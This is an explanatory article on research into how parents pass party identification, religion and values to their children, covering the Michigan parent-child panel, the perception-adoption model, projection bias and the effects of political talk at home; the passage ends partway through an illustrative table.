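# Household conditions that strengthen or weaken the transmission of values from parents to children

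## How do researchers measure what parents pass on, and what counts as a condition?

Children tend to grow up to share their parents' politics and religion. Political scientists and sociologists study this as part of socialization, the process by which young people acquire the beliefs and loyalties of the society around them, and have surveyed families about it since the 1930s. Among American families in the 1960s, the resemblance was strong for party and church but weak for many other opinions. On any one subject, some children matched their parents exactly while others ended up at the far end of the scale. Much of the later research has tried to explain this difference by looking at how much the household talks about politics, whether mother and father agree, and how well parent and child get on.

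Transmission means that a child comes to hold a value or allegiance because a parent holds it. Surveys don't observe this directly. They measure parent-child correspondence, which is how closely children's answers follow their parents' answers to the same question. A mother and daughter may both vote Democratic because the mother influenced her daughter, because both live in a Democratic town, or partly because they share genes. In *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values*, Jennings and Niemi (1966) treated a positive correlation as only a first reason to suspect transmission, but they thought a weak one allowed a researcher to say with some assurance that little transmission was going on. That is a little too confident. If people answer a question almost at random from one month to the next, the correlation will be low even if parents did influence their children. Jennings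 and Niemi themselves list unstable attitudes among the reasons for low correlations.

### Why researchers interview both generations

The cheapest way to compare two generations is to ask one person about both, and much of the early evidence came from people recalling or guessing their parents' politics. But people who do not know what a parent thinks tend to assume the parent shares their view. This projection makes parents and children look more alike than they are.

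*The Difference Between Self-reported and Perceived Survey Measures* (Boonen, Quintelier and Hooghe, 2015) compared teenagers' beliefs about their parents' votes with the parents' own answers in 2,085 Belgian families. Of the teenagers, 53.3% believed that both parents would vote for the same party as they would, but all three family members chose the same party in only 27.7% of families. Actual agreement was more common where the family talked about politics, where the parents were close together on the left-right scale, and where the father was firmly committed to his party. None of these conditions made a detectable difference to whether teenagers believed the family agreed, so a researcher with only the teenagers' reports would have concluded that the home hardly mattered.

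The better studies therefore question parent and child separately and match their answers into pairs.

### The Michigan study

The most heavily used set of parent-child pairs comes from the University of Michigan, whose interviewers spoke to 1,669 high-school seniors in the spring of 1965. According to the archive record, *Youth-Parent Socialization Panel Study, 1965-1982* (Jennings, Markus and Niemi, 2007), the seniors came from a national sample of 97 schools, with 15 to 21 picked at random in each. The researchers also chose at random whether to approach a student's father, mother or both, with a third of the students in each group. Without this random choice, the interviewers would probably have spoken to whichever parent liked talking about politics. Jennings and Niemi interviewed at least one parent for 94% of the students and both for 26%. Where both took part, each of the two parent-child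 pairs is given half weight.

The researchers chose high school seniors because most were about to leave home, their civics lessons were over, and they did not yet have jobs, marriages or voting records that could move their views away from their parents'. This choice excluded the roughly 26% of that age group who had already dropped out of school.

The interviewers went back to both generations in 1973 and 1982, and to the former students again in 1997. *Politics Across Generations* (Jennings, Stoker and Bowers 2001), a working paper published in revised form in 2009, reports that 935 former students, 56% of the original group, answered all four times, and that 636 parent-child pairs stayed in the study throughout. In 1997 the project also sent questionnaires to the former students' own children aged 15 and over. Of a possible 1,435, 768 responded, with an average age of 23. The teenagers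 of 1965 therefore appear in the data first as children and then as parents, so researchers can check whether a finding from the 1960s applies only to that period.

The study lost nearly half of its sample. The seniors who stayed had been slightly more interested in politics, slightly more liberal and more likely to discuss politics with family and friends, but whether a senior stayed or left never accounted for more than 2% of the variation in these political measures. Homes with little political talk are therefore somewhat underrepresented in the later waves.

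### Correlations and slopes

The most obvious measure of similarity is the percentage of parent-child pairs who give the same answer, but this figure depends on how many categories the answers are sorted into. On the seven-point scale of party identification, which runs from strong Democrat through independent to strong Republican, a third of the 1965 pairs gave identical answers. Merging the seven points into Democrat, independent and Republican raises agreement among the same pairs to 59%.

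A correlation is less affected by this. It runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely the children's ranking matches the parents' ranking, for example whether the most Republican parents have the most Republican children. A shift that affects a whole generation does not change it. About three in five of the parents in 1965 were more cynical about government than their own child, but a correlation would not show that difference as long as the most cynical parents still had the most cynical children.

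The third tool is the regression slope. Suppose that both generations' answers run from 0 (strong Democrat) to 1 (strong Republican), and fit a straight line:

Youth = b0 + b1 Parent

The slope b1 is the average difference between children whose parents sit at opposite ends of the scale. Tyler and Iyengar (2022) explain in *Learning to Dislike Your Opponents* that a slope of 0 means the parent's answer does not help predict the child's, and a slope of 1 means children inherit the parent's position. If the slope for party identification is .55, the children of strong Republicans stand, on average, .55 of the scale's length away from the children of strong Democrats. A seven-point scale has six steps, so the gap is about 3.3 steps, slightly more than the three steps from strong Democrat to pure independent.

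The real figure for 1965 is very close to that. In Jennings and Niemi's table, the children of strong Democrats average 1.2 steps from the Democratic end and the children of strong Republicans 4.4 steps, a gap of 3.2 steps, or .53 of the scale. A line through all seven groups of parents has a slope of about .54. Individual children varied widely around these averages. Only about three in ten children of strong Republicans were strong Republicans themselves, and nearly one in ten called themselves Democrats.

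Jennings and colleagues preferred slopes because they were comparing surveys up to 32 years apart. If parents' views on an issue are more alike in one decade than in another, the correlation changes even when each child follows his or her parent just as closely. The slope is much less sensitive to this, but using it means assuming that influence runs from parent to child, which a correlation doesn't require. The team repeated the analysis with ordinary correlations and with a measure of absolute similarity, and the basic findings held.

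Careless or wavering answers by parents lower both slopes and correlations. Dalton's earlier reanalysis of the 1965 data corrected for unreliable measurement and found more parent-child agreement than the raw figures had shown. For this reason, published slopes and correlations understate how closely parents and children agree, though they may still overstate how much parents pass on.

### How much correspondence there is to explain

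How closely parents and children agreed in 1965 depended heavily on the subject. The figures below, from Jennings and Niemi, are tau-beta coefficients, a type of rank correlation that is lower than the ordinary correlation for the same data. *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (Jennings and Niemi, 1968), the journal version, reports an ordinary correlation of .59 for party identification.

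| Subject | Parent-child correspondence, 1965 (tau-beta) |
|---|---|
| Party identification | .47 |
| Federal role in integrating schools | .34 |
| Whether the Bible is God's word | .30 |
| Prayer in schools | .29 |
| Feelings toward Catholics | .28 |
| Feelings toward labor unions | .22 |
| Feelings toward Black Americans | .20 |
| Whether an elected Communist may take office | .13 |
| Cynicism (or trust) about government | .12 |
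| Feelings toward big business | .08 |
| Whether someone may speak publicly against religion | .05 |

Agreement on religion was also uneven. Parent and child named the same denomination in 74% of pairs, compared with 59% who shared a broad party label, but their views of the Bible matched no better than their views on school integration. Jennings and colleagues later analyzed twelve measures, including presidential vote and church attendance, and found much the same ordering. In 1965, parents and children were most alike in partisanship, religion, views on racial questions and political knowledge. Their similarity in political interest was low, which the researchers found hard to explain, since similar education and income ought to make family members alike in this, if in nothing else.

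As groups, parents and children can hold similar views on average even when individual children only weakly resemble their own parents. In 1965, parents and students rated eight social groups from 0 to 100, and the two generations' mean scores differed by only 2.2 points on average. Within families, the ordinary correlations between parents' and students' ratings ranged from .12 to .36.

The similarity between parents and children also changes over time. Tyler and Iyengar asked teenagers and parents how far they trusted each party and took the difference between the two scores. The slope of child on parent was .23 in 1980 and .74 in 2019. The earlier survey covered only Wisconsin and the later one the whole country, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but geography is unlikely to explain a rise that large. Over the same period, agreement on party between children and partisan parents rose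 from 56% to about 81%. Any claim that a feature of the home adds .1 to a slope should be read against changes of this size in the wider society.

### When a household condition counts

A condition matters here if it makes parent-child correspondence stronger or weaker. Statisticians call such a condition a moderator, and they test for one by adding two terms to the line:

Youth = b0 + b1 Parent + b2 Condition + b3 (Parent × Condition)

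For example, the condition could be political talk at home, scored 0 for families that never talk about politics and 1 for families that talk about it constantly. When the score is 0, the last two terms are zero and the slope is b1. When the score is 1, the slope is b1 + b3. If b1 is .40 and b3 is .20, children of parents at opposite ends of the scale differ by .40 of its length in families that never talk about politics and by .60 in families that constantly do. The coefficient b3, called the interaction, is the only evidence that talk is a moderator.

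The coefficient b2 measures a condition's direct effect on children. It is easily confused with b3, which measures whether the condition changes how closely children resemble their parents. If political talk makes teenagers better informed by the same amount whether their parents are well informed or ignorant, b2 is positive and b3 is zero, because the talk has affected the children without making them more like their parents. A finding that children from talkative homes "know more about politics" is about b2, and doesn't show whether those children copy their parents more closely.

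Some studies compare correlations in two groups of families instead of using the equation. This can mislead, because a wider spread of views among parents raises the correlation even where the slope is identical. Parents who talk about politics a great deal, for example, may also hold more extreme views. Other studies, such as that of Boonen and colleagues, predict whether parent and child match. This suits a country with many parties that don't fit on a single scale, but it counts a child who chooses a party similar to the parent's the same as one who chooses a very different party.

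A significant b3 shows only a difference between kinds of household. Families that talk about politics differ in many other ways from families that don't, and the equation does not identify which difference explains the result.

### Social learning theory

Most researchers drew, explicitly or implicitly, on the work of the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura when choosing which conditions to study. In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) argued that children pick up language and a culture's religious and political practices from models, people whose behaviour they watch. He accepted the older view that people repeat what brings rewards and drop what brings punishment, but thought this process far too slow and hazardous to account for most of what people know. For example, no one could teach a child a language by waiting for the right sounds and rewarding them.

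According to textbooks such as OpenStax, learning by watching takes four steps. The learner must attend to the model, remember what the model did, be able to reproduce it, and have a motive for doing so. Attention depends partly on the behaviour itself. TECFA's *Social Learning Theory (A. Bandura)*, a summary of Bandura's later work, lists the features that matter, including how distinctive, common, complex and emotionally charged the behaviour is. As for motive, Bandura noted that people who understand which behaviour earns a reward, but do not care for the reward, may ignore the lesson or even do the opposite.

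Applied to families, the theory predicts that children will best copy parental cues that are frequent, consistent and hard to miss. Jennings and Niemi used similar reasoning to explain why parents in their data passed on their church more reliably than their party. A child goes to the same church every week, usually with the rest of the family, and often becomes a formal member. Party loyalty comes up mainly around elections, parents don't always vote for their own party, and a child can do little to take part beyond wearing a badge. The theory also fits the result at the bottom of the table, since few families spend much time discussing the rights of elected Communists.

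Cynicism about government is a stronger test because another theory predicted the opposite result. If children absorb a basic attitude toward authority before school and television influence them, trust in government should pass from parent to child more reliably than opinions about particular policies. The parent-child correlation for cynicism was .12, far below the correlation for school integration.

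Findings on differences between households are less consistent. The 1966 paper tested the sex of parent and child, the affection between them, the degree of parental control and the family's involvement in politics. It found that none of these did much to distinguish parent-child pairs with similar values from pairs with different ones, and it rejected its hypothesis about politics in the home. A generation later, Jennings and colleagues studied the same families and their descendants and concluded that children resemble their parents more in highly political homes and on subjects where the parent's cues are clear and consistent.

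## Do children know what their parents believe?

A boy who wants to vote like his Republican mother, but thinks she is a Democrat, may end up voting Democratic. *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification* (Ojeda and Hatemi 2015) proposed a two-step model of transmission that allows for such mistakes. In the perception step, a child forms a belief, right or wrong, about which party the parent supports. In the adoption step, the child adopts or rejects the perceived party, consciously or not. Transmission occurs only if the child identifies the parent's party correctly and adopts it.

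Most earlier researchers only compared the parent's answer with the child's. When the two differed, they usually concluded that the parent had sent weak or inconsistent cues. Under the two-step model, the child may also have known which party the parent supported and preferred another. A household condition that helps children learn what their parents think may therefore do nothing to make them agree.

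### Four possible outcomes

To test the model, researchers need to know the parent's party, the child's party, and the party the child attributes to the parent. The Health and Lifestyles Study, a 1988 survey of 8,636 American families, collected all three. Respondents said whether they and several of their relatives always or usually supported one of the two main parties, or varied in their support. Ojeda and Hatemi grouped these answers into Republican, independent and Democrat. They did the same with the National Longitudinal Study of Youth, which asked mothers and their children similar questions in 2006 and 2008.

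| Child's belief about the parent's party | Child's own party | Mothers, 1988 | Fathers, 1988 | Mothers, 2006–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same as the belief | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Correct | Different | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Mistaken | Same as the belief | 18.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Mistaken | Different | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |

About 70% of the children in the 1988 mother-child pairs knew their mother's party, and 65% supported the party they thought she supported, but only 46.5% both knew her party and supported it. Most of the children were adults, aged 35 on average in 1988 and 25 in the later study, so they had had many years to find out.

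Ojeda and Hatemi illustrate the bottom row with a Republican couple who have two children. The daughter knows that her parents are Republicans and wants to be one too. The son thinks they are Democrats, rejects that party, and becomes a Republican. A study that compares only the parents' and children's own answers would count both children as successes for the parents, although the son matches them because he was wrong about their party and rejected the one he thought they supported. A son who wrongly thought his parents were Democrats but became a Republican because of his friends would also fall into this row.

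The table limits how common such matches can be. Among the mother-child pairs of 1988, the 46.5% in the top row all match. None in the two middle rows match, because those children supported a different party from their mother. In the bottom row, the child's party may be either the mother's real one or the third option, so the total share of matching pairs must lie between 46.5% and 58.2%. Double errors are a real flaw in the older method, but they can account for at most a fifth of the matches.

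Ojeda and Hatemi went further and argued that transmission fails in most families and that this overturns a core assumption of the field. But the 46.5% figure is a poor measure of influence. It can overstate influence because some pairs would match without any. Of the children in the 1988 study, 39% supported the Republicans, 25% the Democrats and 36% varied. If parents' answers had the same spread, about 34% of random pairs would agree. The figure can also understate influence. If a Republican father talks his daughter out of voting Democratic and into independence, he has clearly influenced her, but the table counts her as rejecting his party.

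### Beliefs about parents predict better than parents' own answers

Sociologists had noticed long before 2015 that children's beliefs about their parents' opinions matter. Acock and Bengtson, whose 1980 study Ojeda and Hatemi quote, examined 446 sets of parents and children belonging to a Los Angeles health plan. They found that children's attitudes were predicted by the opinions children attributed to their parents ("what their children think they think"), while the parents' actual opinions had little direct bearing. In the same year Tedin, with a sample of only 155, found greater transmission among children who knew their parents' political preferences. Tedin took a child's knowledge as a sign of how well the parent had communicated, whereas Ojeda and Hatemi put more weight on how the child notices and interprets the cues. Ojeda and Hatemi also built on a 1999 paper by Westholm, which traced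 a "perceptual pathway" from parents' political values to their children's.

The newer data show the same pattern for party. In the 1988 study, mothers' answers about their own party correlated at .39 with their children's answers about theirs. The party that children attributed to their mothers correlated at .70 with the mothers' own answers and at .51 with the children's. In the later study, the same three correlations for mothers were .46, .61 and .63.

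Ojeda and Hatemi then predicted each child's party from both the parent's own answer and the child's belief about the parent's party, controlling for factors such as age, sex and education. For mothers in 1988, a difference of one standard deviation in the child's belief changed the probability that the child would usually support the Democrats by 15 percentage points, while the same difference in the mother's actual party changed it by 1 point. For fathers, the figures were 14 points and 2. In the later study, which measured only whether the child was a Democrat, they were 23 and 4. When the researchers put both parents into one model, neither parent's actual party had a detectable direct link to the child's. They also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between the parent's party and the child's passed through the child's belief, and found that almost all of the parent's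 influence did.

*The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (Hatemi and Ojeda, 2020) repeated the analysis with 4,852 parent-child pairs, adding the Michigan study to the two other surveys. Transmission again occurred less than half the time.

### Which conditions act at which step

The 2015 study tested political talk and parental support at each step. To measure talk, it used the later survey, which asked children how often they had heard the adults in their household talk about politics while they were growing up. About 22% said never, 48% once in a while, and 12% very or extremely often. The more talk children reported, the more closely their belief about their mother's party matched her actual party. But talk made no detectable difference to whether they adopted the party they believed was hers.

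That contrast is weaker than it sounds because the two estimates' margins of error overlap. Each step up the five-point talk scale multiplied the odds ratio linking the mother's party to the child's belief about it by 1.44 (margin of error about 1.16 to 1.79). It multiplied the odds ratio linking that belief to the child's own party by 1.10 (about .93 to 1.29). The data support an effect of talk on how accurately children perceive their mother's party, and they don't rule out a smaller effect on whether children adopt the party they perceive.

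Ojeda and Hatemi measured parental support using the 1988 study, which asked respondents to what extent their parents listened to their worries, understood how they thought and felt, and would lend them a few hundred dollars if they really needed it. Children with supportive parents were no better at identifying their parents' party, but they were more likely to support the party they believed their parents supported. For mothers, the odds ratio linking the child's belief to the child's own party rose from about 1.5 at the bottom of the 12-point support scale to about 3.2 at the top (1 would mean no link). A well-supported child who is wrong about the mother's party is therefore especially likely to support a different party from hers.

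The 2020 article widened the test to four conditions: household politicization (how politically active the parents are and how often the family talks about politics), closeness (the warmth and support a child reports from a parent), value strength (how far the parent's views lie from the neutral midpoint), and the child's education. According to the article's summary, politicization improves children's perception of their parents' views but plays no role in whether they adopt them. Closeness and value strength make children want to be like their parents but don't help them recognize their parents' views. Education has no effect on perception but makes children more likely to reject the party they attribute to a parent.

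The journal that published *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* accidentally printed the adoption table twice and omitted the perception table, so for two years readers could not check the claims about perception. Linet Durmuşoğlu, a political scientist in Amsterdam, noticed the mistake, and Hatemi and Ojeda's erratum (2022) supplied the missing results. Each number below shows how much more closely a child's belief follows the parent's party when the condition rises by one unit. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

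| Condition | Michigan study | 1988 study, mothers | 1988 study, fathers | 2006–08 study, mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household politicization | .390* | not tested | not tested | .372* |
| Closeness | .110 | -.027 | -.017 | not tested |
| Parent's value strength | -.044 | .003 | -.018 | not tested |
| Child's education | .063 | .050 | .052 | .176* |

The conditions are measured in different units, so it is safer to compare estimates within a row than between rows. Politicization helped children perceive their parents' beliefs in two separate samples collected some forty years apart, which is good evidence by the standards of this field. The Michigan data alone are compatible with a modest benefit from closeness, since the margin of error is about -.05 to .27. But both estimates for closeness from the 1988 study are slightly below zero, and the table shows no sign that value strength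 helps either.

According to the article's summary, education does not affect how well children perceive their mother's party, but all four estimates are positive, and the one from 2006–08 is much larger than chance would explain. In that sample, at least, educated children were better at recognizing their mother's party. If education also makes children more willing to reject that party, the two effects would partly cancel out in an ordinary comparison of parents and children. That might explain why earlier researchers thought education was unimportant.

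### Did the child adopt the view or project it?

No survey measures adoption directly, so Ojeda and Hatemi record it whenever a child's own party matches the one the child attributes to the parent. But children who project their own party onto a parent give the same answers. A woman who became a Democrat at college and never learned her father's politics may assume that he is a Democrat too. If he is, she is counted in the top row of the first table as a case of transmission. If he is a Republican, she is counted as having adopted a mistaken perception, although she took nothing from him.

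Parents and children often project their own values onto each other. Stattin and Kim (2018) modelled this in *Both parents and adolescents project their own values when perceiving each other's values* and found that both sides projected substantially and neither was very accurate. The Belgian teenagers whom Boonen and colleagues surveyed probably did the same when they overestimated how often the whole family would vote the same way.

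In the 1988 figures, 67% of children who were right about their mother's party supported that party. Among those who were wrong, 61% supported the party they wrongly attributed to her. This pattern could arise if children adopted the party they mistakenly believed was their mother's, or if they guessed her party from their own.

The correlations can't settle the matter either. For mothers in 1988, the correlation was .39 between the mother's party and the child's, .70 between the mother's party and the child's belief about it, and .51 between that belief and the child's own party. If influence ran entirely through the belief, a simple chain would predict a mother-child correlation of .70 × .51, or .36, close to the actual .39.

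Now suppose instead that the child's belief has no effect whatever on the child's party. Children resemble their mothers because of shared genes, a shared neighborhood or a shared church, which accounts for the .39. The belief is then a blend of the mother's real party, with a weight of .59, and the child's own party, with a weight of .28. These weights give back all three correlations:

Mother and belief: .59 + (.39 × .28) = .70

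Belief and child: .28 + (.39 × .59) = .51

The exact fit shows that the data are consistent with both accounts, but it is not evidence that the second is true, since three adjustable numbers can usually reproduce three correlations. If the first account is right, telling a daughter that she is wrong about her mother's politics would tend to change her own politics, whereas if the second is right, she would correct her opinion of her mother and vote as before. The regressions in which the parent's actual party adds almost nothing cannot distinguish between the accounts, because both would produce that result.

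Durmuşoğlu's research in the Netherlands found that parents and children influence each other's politics, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Dutch adolescents are more politically independent than often assumed* (2025). If a son persuades his father to support the son's party, both will name that party and the son will know that his father supports it. A single survey would put them in the top row, even though the son influenced the father.

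### Mistakes in the answers

When children project their own views onto their parents, they seem to have adopted their parents' values more often than they really have. Careless or wavering answers make children seem unaware of views they know well. A hypothetical example shows how large this second effect can be.

Imagine 100 families in which transmission is complete. Every mother is a Republican, every child knows it, and every child is a Republican because of her. Each family gives the three answers a survey needs, and each answer has a 10% chance of coming out as "independent" on the day, perhaps because the person is annoyed with a candidate or misreads the question. The slips are unrelated to one another. The three answers will then agree in about 73 families (.9 × .9 × .9, plus a tiny chance that all three slip together). The other 27 divide equally among the remaining rows of the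 table:

- In 9 families, the child appears to know the mother's party and reject it.
- In 9 families, the child appears to adopt a mistaken perception.
- In 9 families, the child appears to reject a mistaken perception, and so matches the mother through two errors.

None of these failures happened. With a 20% chance of a slip, the apparent success rate falls to 52%, not far above the 46.5% in the real 1988 data. Nobody has shown that a fifth of answers about party are slips, and real slips are unlikely to be so evenly spread, so we cannot conclude that real transmission is nearly complete. But a success rate just under one half does not by itself show that most children misread or reject their parents.

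Merging the answers into three categories can make children look either more or less accurate than they are. Ojeda and Hatemi point out that it makes their count more generous, because a child who says that a parent "usually" supports the Republicans is counted as correct even if the parent said "always". But it also turns a small difference at the edge of a category into a complete error. If a mother says that her vote varies and her son says that she usually supports the Republicans, he is only one step off on the original scale but is counted as wrong about her party. In the later survey, the children had only three options for describing their mothers, while the mothers described themselves on a seven-point scale that included "leaning" toward a party. Some mothers also answered up to two years after their children did, so a child who had been right would look mistaken if his mother had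 since changed her mind.

These errors also make it harder to interpret the finding that parents influence children's values almost exclusively through what children think their parents believe. Random errors in children's reports about their parents would make these perceptions look less important than they are, while children's projection of their own values onto their parents would make them look more important. Researchers can't tell how far off the finding is without knowing the size of each error.

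### What repeated interviews could separate

Panel data, which follow the same families over time, could separate some of these explanations if children report both their own and their parents' politics at every interview. If children adopt the politics they perceive in their parents, a daughter who comes to believe that her father is a Democrat should drift toward the Democrats afterward. If children project their own politics onto their parents, she should become a Democrat first and describe her father as one later. Both may happen, and a panel could estimate the extent of each.

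Parents who switch parties would provide an especially useful test of the perception-adoption account. If the account is right, children who notice the switch should be more likely to follow it than children who miss it. If both groups switch at the same rate, an event that affected the whole family is a better explanation than a change in what the children believed about their parents.

Repeated interviews also help distinguish a one-time slip from a lasting misperception. A daughter who calls her Republican mother an independent in one interview, but a Republican in the interviews before and after, probably knew all along, whereas a daughter who calls her a Democrat in all three has misperceived her. Panels still have limits, because a scandal or a popular candidate can change both a child's party and the child's picture of the parent between two interviews. A more direct test would be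 to tell some children, chosen at random, what their parents actually think, and then check whether the children's own views change.

### Values are harder to see than parties

General values such as respect for tradition are less visible to children than political parties, which have names they can read or hear. The conditions for perceiving these values also seem to differ. Knafo and Schwartz (2003), in *Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values*, asked 547 Israeli adolescents aged 16 to 18 what values their parents wanted them to hold, and asked the parents the same question. Adolescents were more accurate when their parents agreed with each other and when they saw their parents as warm and responsive. They were less accurate when they saw conflict over values in the family or had indifferent or autocratic parents. The findings were similar for two values, tradition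 and hedonism.

Warmth went with more accurate perception in Israel, but closeness did not help American children identify a parent's party. The subject may explain the difference. Attentive parents have many chances to explain why they care about tradition, while even a distant father's children can tell how he votes if he puts a campaign sign on his lawn. The questions also differed, because the Israeli adolescents had to say what their parents wanted *for them*, while the American surveys asked only which party the parent supported. Parents who take an interest in their children are more likely to make clear what they want for them.

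Even within politics, children can identify some of their parents' views more easily than others. In *The Perception and Adoption of Parental Political Orientations in the Dutch Multiparty Context*, Durmuşoğlu (2022) tested the two-step model on 751 pairs of Dutch parents and adolescents aged 14 to 20. The Netherlands has many parties, which might confuse children more than the American two-party system. In the published version, *Puzzling parents?* (Durmuşoğlu, 2023), the adolescents had more trouble placing their parents on the left-right scale than naming the party their parents preferred. To place a parent on the scale, a child must combine the parent's opinions on many subjects, whereas one overheard remark may reveal the party.

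Research on values also gives some of the best evidence that perceiving parents' values and adopting them are separate steps. *Identity formation and parent-child value congruence in adolescence* (Knafo and Schwartz, 2004) classified 267 adolescents by whether they had explored different possibilities for who to be and whether they had committed themselves to one. Those who had explored perceived their parents' values more accurately, while those who had made a commitment were more accepting of the values they attributed to their parents. Adolescents who had committed themselves without exploring therefore tended to accept what they thought their parents valued, but to perceive it less accurately than those who had explored. *Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents*, another study by Knafo and Schwartz, found that among 547 adolescents,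 those who identified with their parents were also more accepting of the values they attributed to them. Projection remains a problem here too, because acceptance is again measured by comparing two answers from the same adolescent.

### Parents and children disagree about how much they talk

Adolescents can misjudge their parents' political sophistication as well as their opinions. In *Why Some Adolescents Are Open To Their Parents' Political Communication*, Stattin, Eckstein and Amnå (2022) studied 505 Swedish upper-secondary students and their parents. They identified one group, 26% of the students, who correctly recognized that their parents were politically sophisticated, and another, 22%, who had sophisticated parents but did not recognize it.

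Parents and their adolescent children agree only weakly on how often they discuss politics. In *Projection Bias and Youth's and Parents' Perceptions of Their Joint Political Discussions*, Stattin, Russo and Kim (2021) asked adolescents and parents in Örebro, Sweden, how often they talked together about the news and about politics or social issues, from never to very often. Parents' and adolescents' answers correlated at only .18 in 509 families with a 13-year-old and .30 in 541 families with a 16-year-old.

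Parents' and children's reports of how much they talked about politics were much more closely related to their own political interest than to each other's reports. Among the 16-year-olds, political interest correlated at .60 with the amount of talk they reported and at .30 with the amount their parents reported. Parents' interest correlated at .46 with their own reports and at .23 with their children's. The pattern among the 13-year-olds was similar. Stattin, Russo and Kim concluded that people project their interest onto the family's conversations, so those who are more interested in politics remember more political talk. They found the same pattern one or two years later, after controlling for each person's first report.

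Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Two short questions measure talk imperfectly, which lowers any correlation between reports. In nearly half the families, only the mother answered for the parents, and she may not have known about conversations with the father. Interest can also grow out of conversation, and interested teenagers may start more conversations. But if parents and teenagers were accurately describing the same conversations, their reports should correlate much more strongly than .18 or .30.

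This weakens the finding that political talk helps children perceive their parents' party. The 2015 study measured talk only by the grown child's memory of it. A child who has always been interested in politics may remember more political conversation and also know which party the mother supports, even if the family talked about politics no more than others did. Asking the parents how much the family talked would help check this, though parents' own interest also biases their reports. An effect of talk is most credible if it appears whether parents or children report the talk, and if it remains after accounting for the child's own interest in politics.

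## Does talking about politics or religion at home make children more like their parents?

Interviewers measure household politicization by asking parents about activities such as going to meetings, giving money to a candidate or trying to change someone's vote. They also ask the parents, the child or both how often politics comes up at home. Because parents and teenagers remember their conversations differently, an index that combines several answers is more reliable than any single question. But researchers can't tell from such an index whether children learned from the conversations or from seeing their parents take part in politics.

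### Party loyalty and civil rights in the Michigan families

In the 2009 version of *Politics Across Generations*, Jennings and colleagues let the slope relating children's responses to their parents' vary with how politicized the household was. Among parent-child pairs from 1965, the slope for party identification rose from .44 in the least politicized homes to .64 in the most politicized. On the seven-point party scale, the children of strong Democrats and strong Republicans therefore differed by an average of about 2.6 steps in the least politicized homes and 3.8 in the most politicized.

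The contrast was much larger among the 1997 pairs, in which the students of 1965 were the parents. Their slope was .19 in the least political homes and .73 in the most political, or about 1.1 steps and 4.4. Children in the most political homes followed their parents at least as closely in 1997 as in 1965, but in the least political homes the parents' party had come to predict the child's only weakly. One possible reason is that party loyalty weakened in the United States after the 1960s, so a child whose parents never mentioned politics was less likely to pick up the family's party from grandparents or neighbors.

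Politicization did not strengthen the resemblance between parents and children on every issue. In 1965, the slopes for racial attitudes and school prayer were no higher in political homes than in others. Jennings and colleagues suggested that children in politicized homes also noticed the civil rights movement, so they heard more both from their parents and from outside the home. The movement doesn't explain the result for prayer, but teenagers who followed the news would also have heard the argument about school prayer, since the Supreme Court had ruled against official prayer and Bible reading in public schools in 1962 and 1963.

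If this explanation is right, talking about politics at home makes the parents' views clearer to the child, but also makes the child pay more attention to people who disagree with the parents. Which effect is larger would depend on what the child hears outside the family, and most children hear much more from outside once they leave home.

### Leaving the parents' party after leaving home

Dinas (2013) argued in *Why Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree?* that the children most likely to adopt their parents' politics are also the most likely to abandon them later. Parents who care about politics give clear cues, so their children start out with similar views, but these parents also tend to raise children who find politics interesting. When those children go to college, start work or marry, they follow the news and join in arguments, which exposes them to more reasons to change their minds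 than peers who ignore politics. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, *Children with politically engaged parents are more likely to deviate* (2013), Dinas adds that people rarely choose a college or job for its politics, so some of what they hear there will contradict what they heard at home.

This account predicts that a conservative's daughter at a left-leaning university will drift left, and will drift further if her parents talked about politics a great deal. Dinas found that children from politicized right-wing homes did shift further left than children from less politicized right-wing homes. Children from politicized homes have also moved right. When white voters in the South abandoned the Democrats over civil rights, the people who led the way were mainly young Southerners from politically engaged homes.

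Dinas's main evidence comes from the Michigan study's later interviews with the former students. According to a review by the historian Milton Gaither for ICHER, which reviews research on home education, opposition to the Vietnam War accounted for 20% of the change in party identification among children of highly politicized families and had no significant effect among the others. Gaither admits that he did not follow all of the statistics, so the 20% figure may be inexact.

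The late 1960s were an unusual time to leave home, so Dinas looked for the same pattern in calmer years. He divided the third generation of the Michigan study, interviewed in 1997, into those aged 16 to 21 and those aged 23 to 29. In the younger group, children of more political parents were politically closer to their parents than other children were. In the older group, they were more likely than others to have moved away from their parents' politics. This compared different people at each age. The British Household Panel Study avoids that problem because it interviewed the same households every year from 1991 to 2008. Dinas followed 710 people who were 16 to 20 and living at home in 1991. Those from politicized homes again became more likely to deviate from their parents, mostly between the ages of 21 and 28.

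Gaither's main objection is that children can leave their parents' party without rejecting their parents' values. The Democrats of the early 1960s included most of the South's segregationists, but by the 1970s the national party stood for civil rights. A young white Southerner who became a Republican in those years did leave his parents' party, but he may have kept their views about race while the Democrats changed theirs. Gaither thinks this objection applies less to the British evidence. It still applies to some extent, since Labour moved toward the center under Tony Blair in the middle of the period.

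A reader of the review raised another difficulty, regression to the mean. Very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, and the children of parents with unusual political views should likewise be closer to the average. Something similar can happen to rates of agreement. Suppose that 80 of 100 children from political homes share their parents' party at 17, compared with 60 of 100 from quiet homes. Over the next ten years, a quarter of the children who agree with their parents stop agreeing, and a quarter of those who disagree start agreeing. The gap then shrinks from 20 children to 10, with 65 in agreement from political homes and 55 from quiet homes, even though every child was equally likely to change.

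Under these rules the gap could shrink but never reverse, so a narrowing gap is weak evidence for Dinas's claim. The older group in 1997 is better evidence, because in that group the children of political parents had come to agree with their parents less than the other children did. A still better test would compare only children who agreed with their parents at 17 and check whether those from political homes were more likely to stop agreeing later.

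### Why the Michigan data seem to support both sides

In a result that seems to contradict Dinas, Jennings and colleagues reported that children who matched their parents when leaving home changed less in later life than those who did not. Children from political homes are more likely to match their parents, at least on party, so one might expect them to change less as adults.

The two findings can both be true, because one compares children who match their parents with children who don't, while the other compares kinds of home. Imagine 100 children from political homes and 100 from quiet ones, with these numbers changing party as adults:

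| Home | Matched parents at 17 | Of these, later changed | Did not match at 17 | Of these, later changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 70 | 21 (30%) | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Quiet | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |

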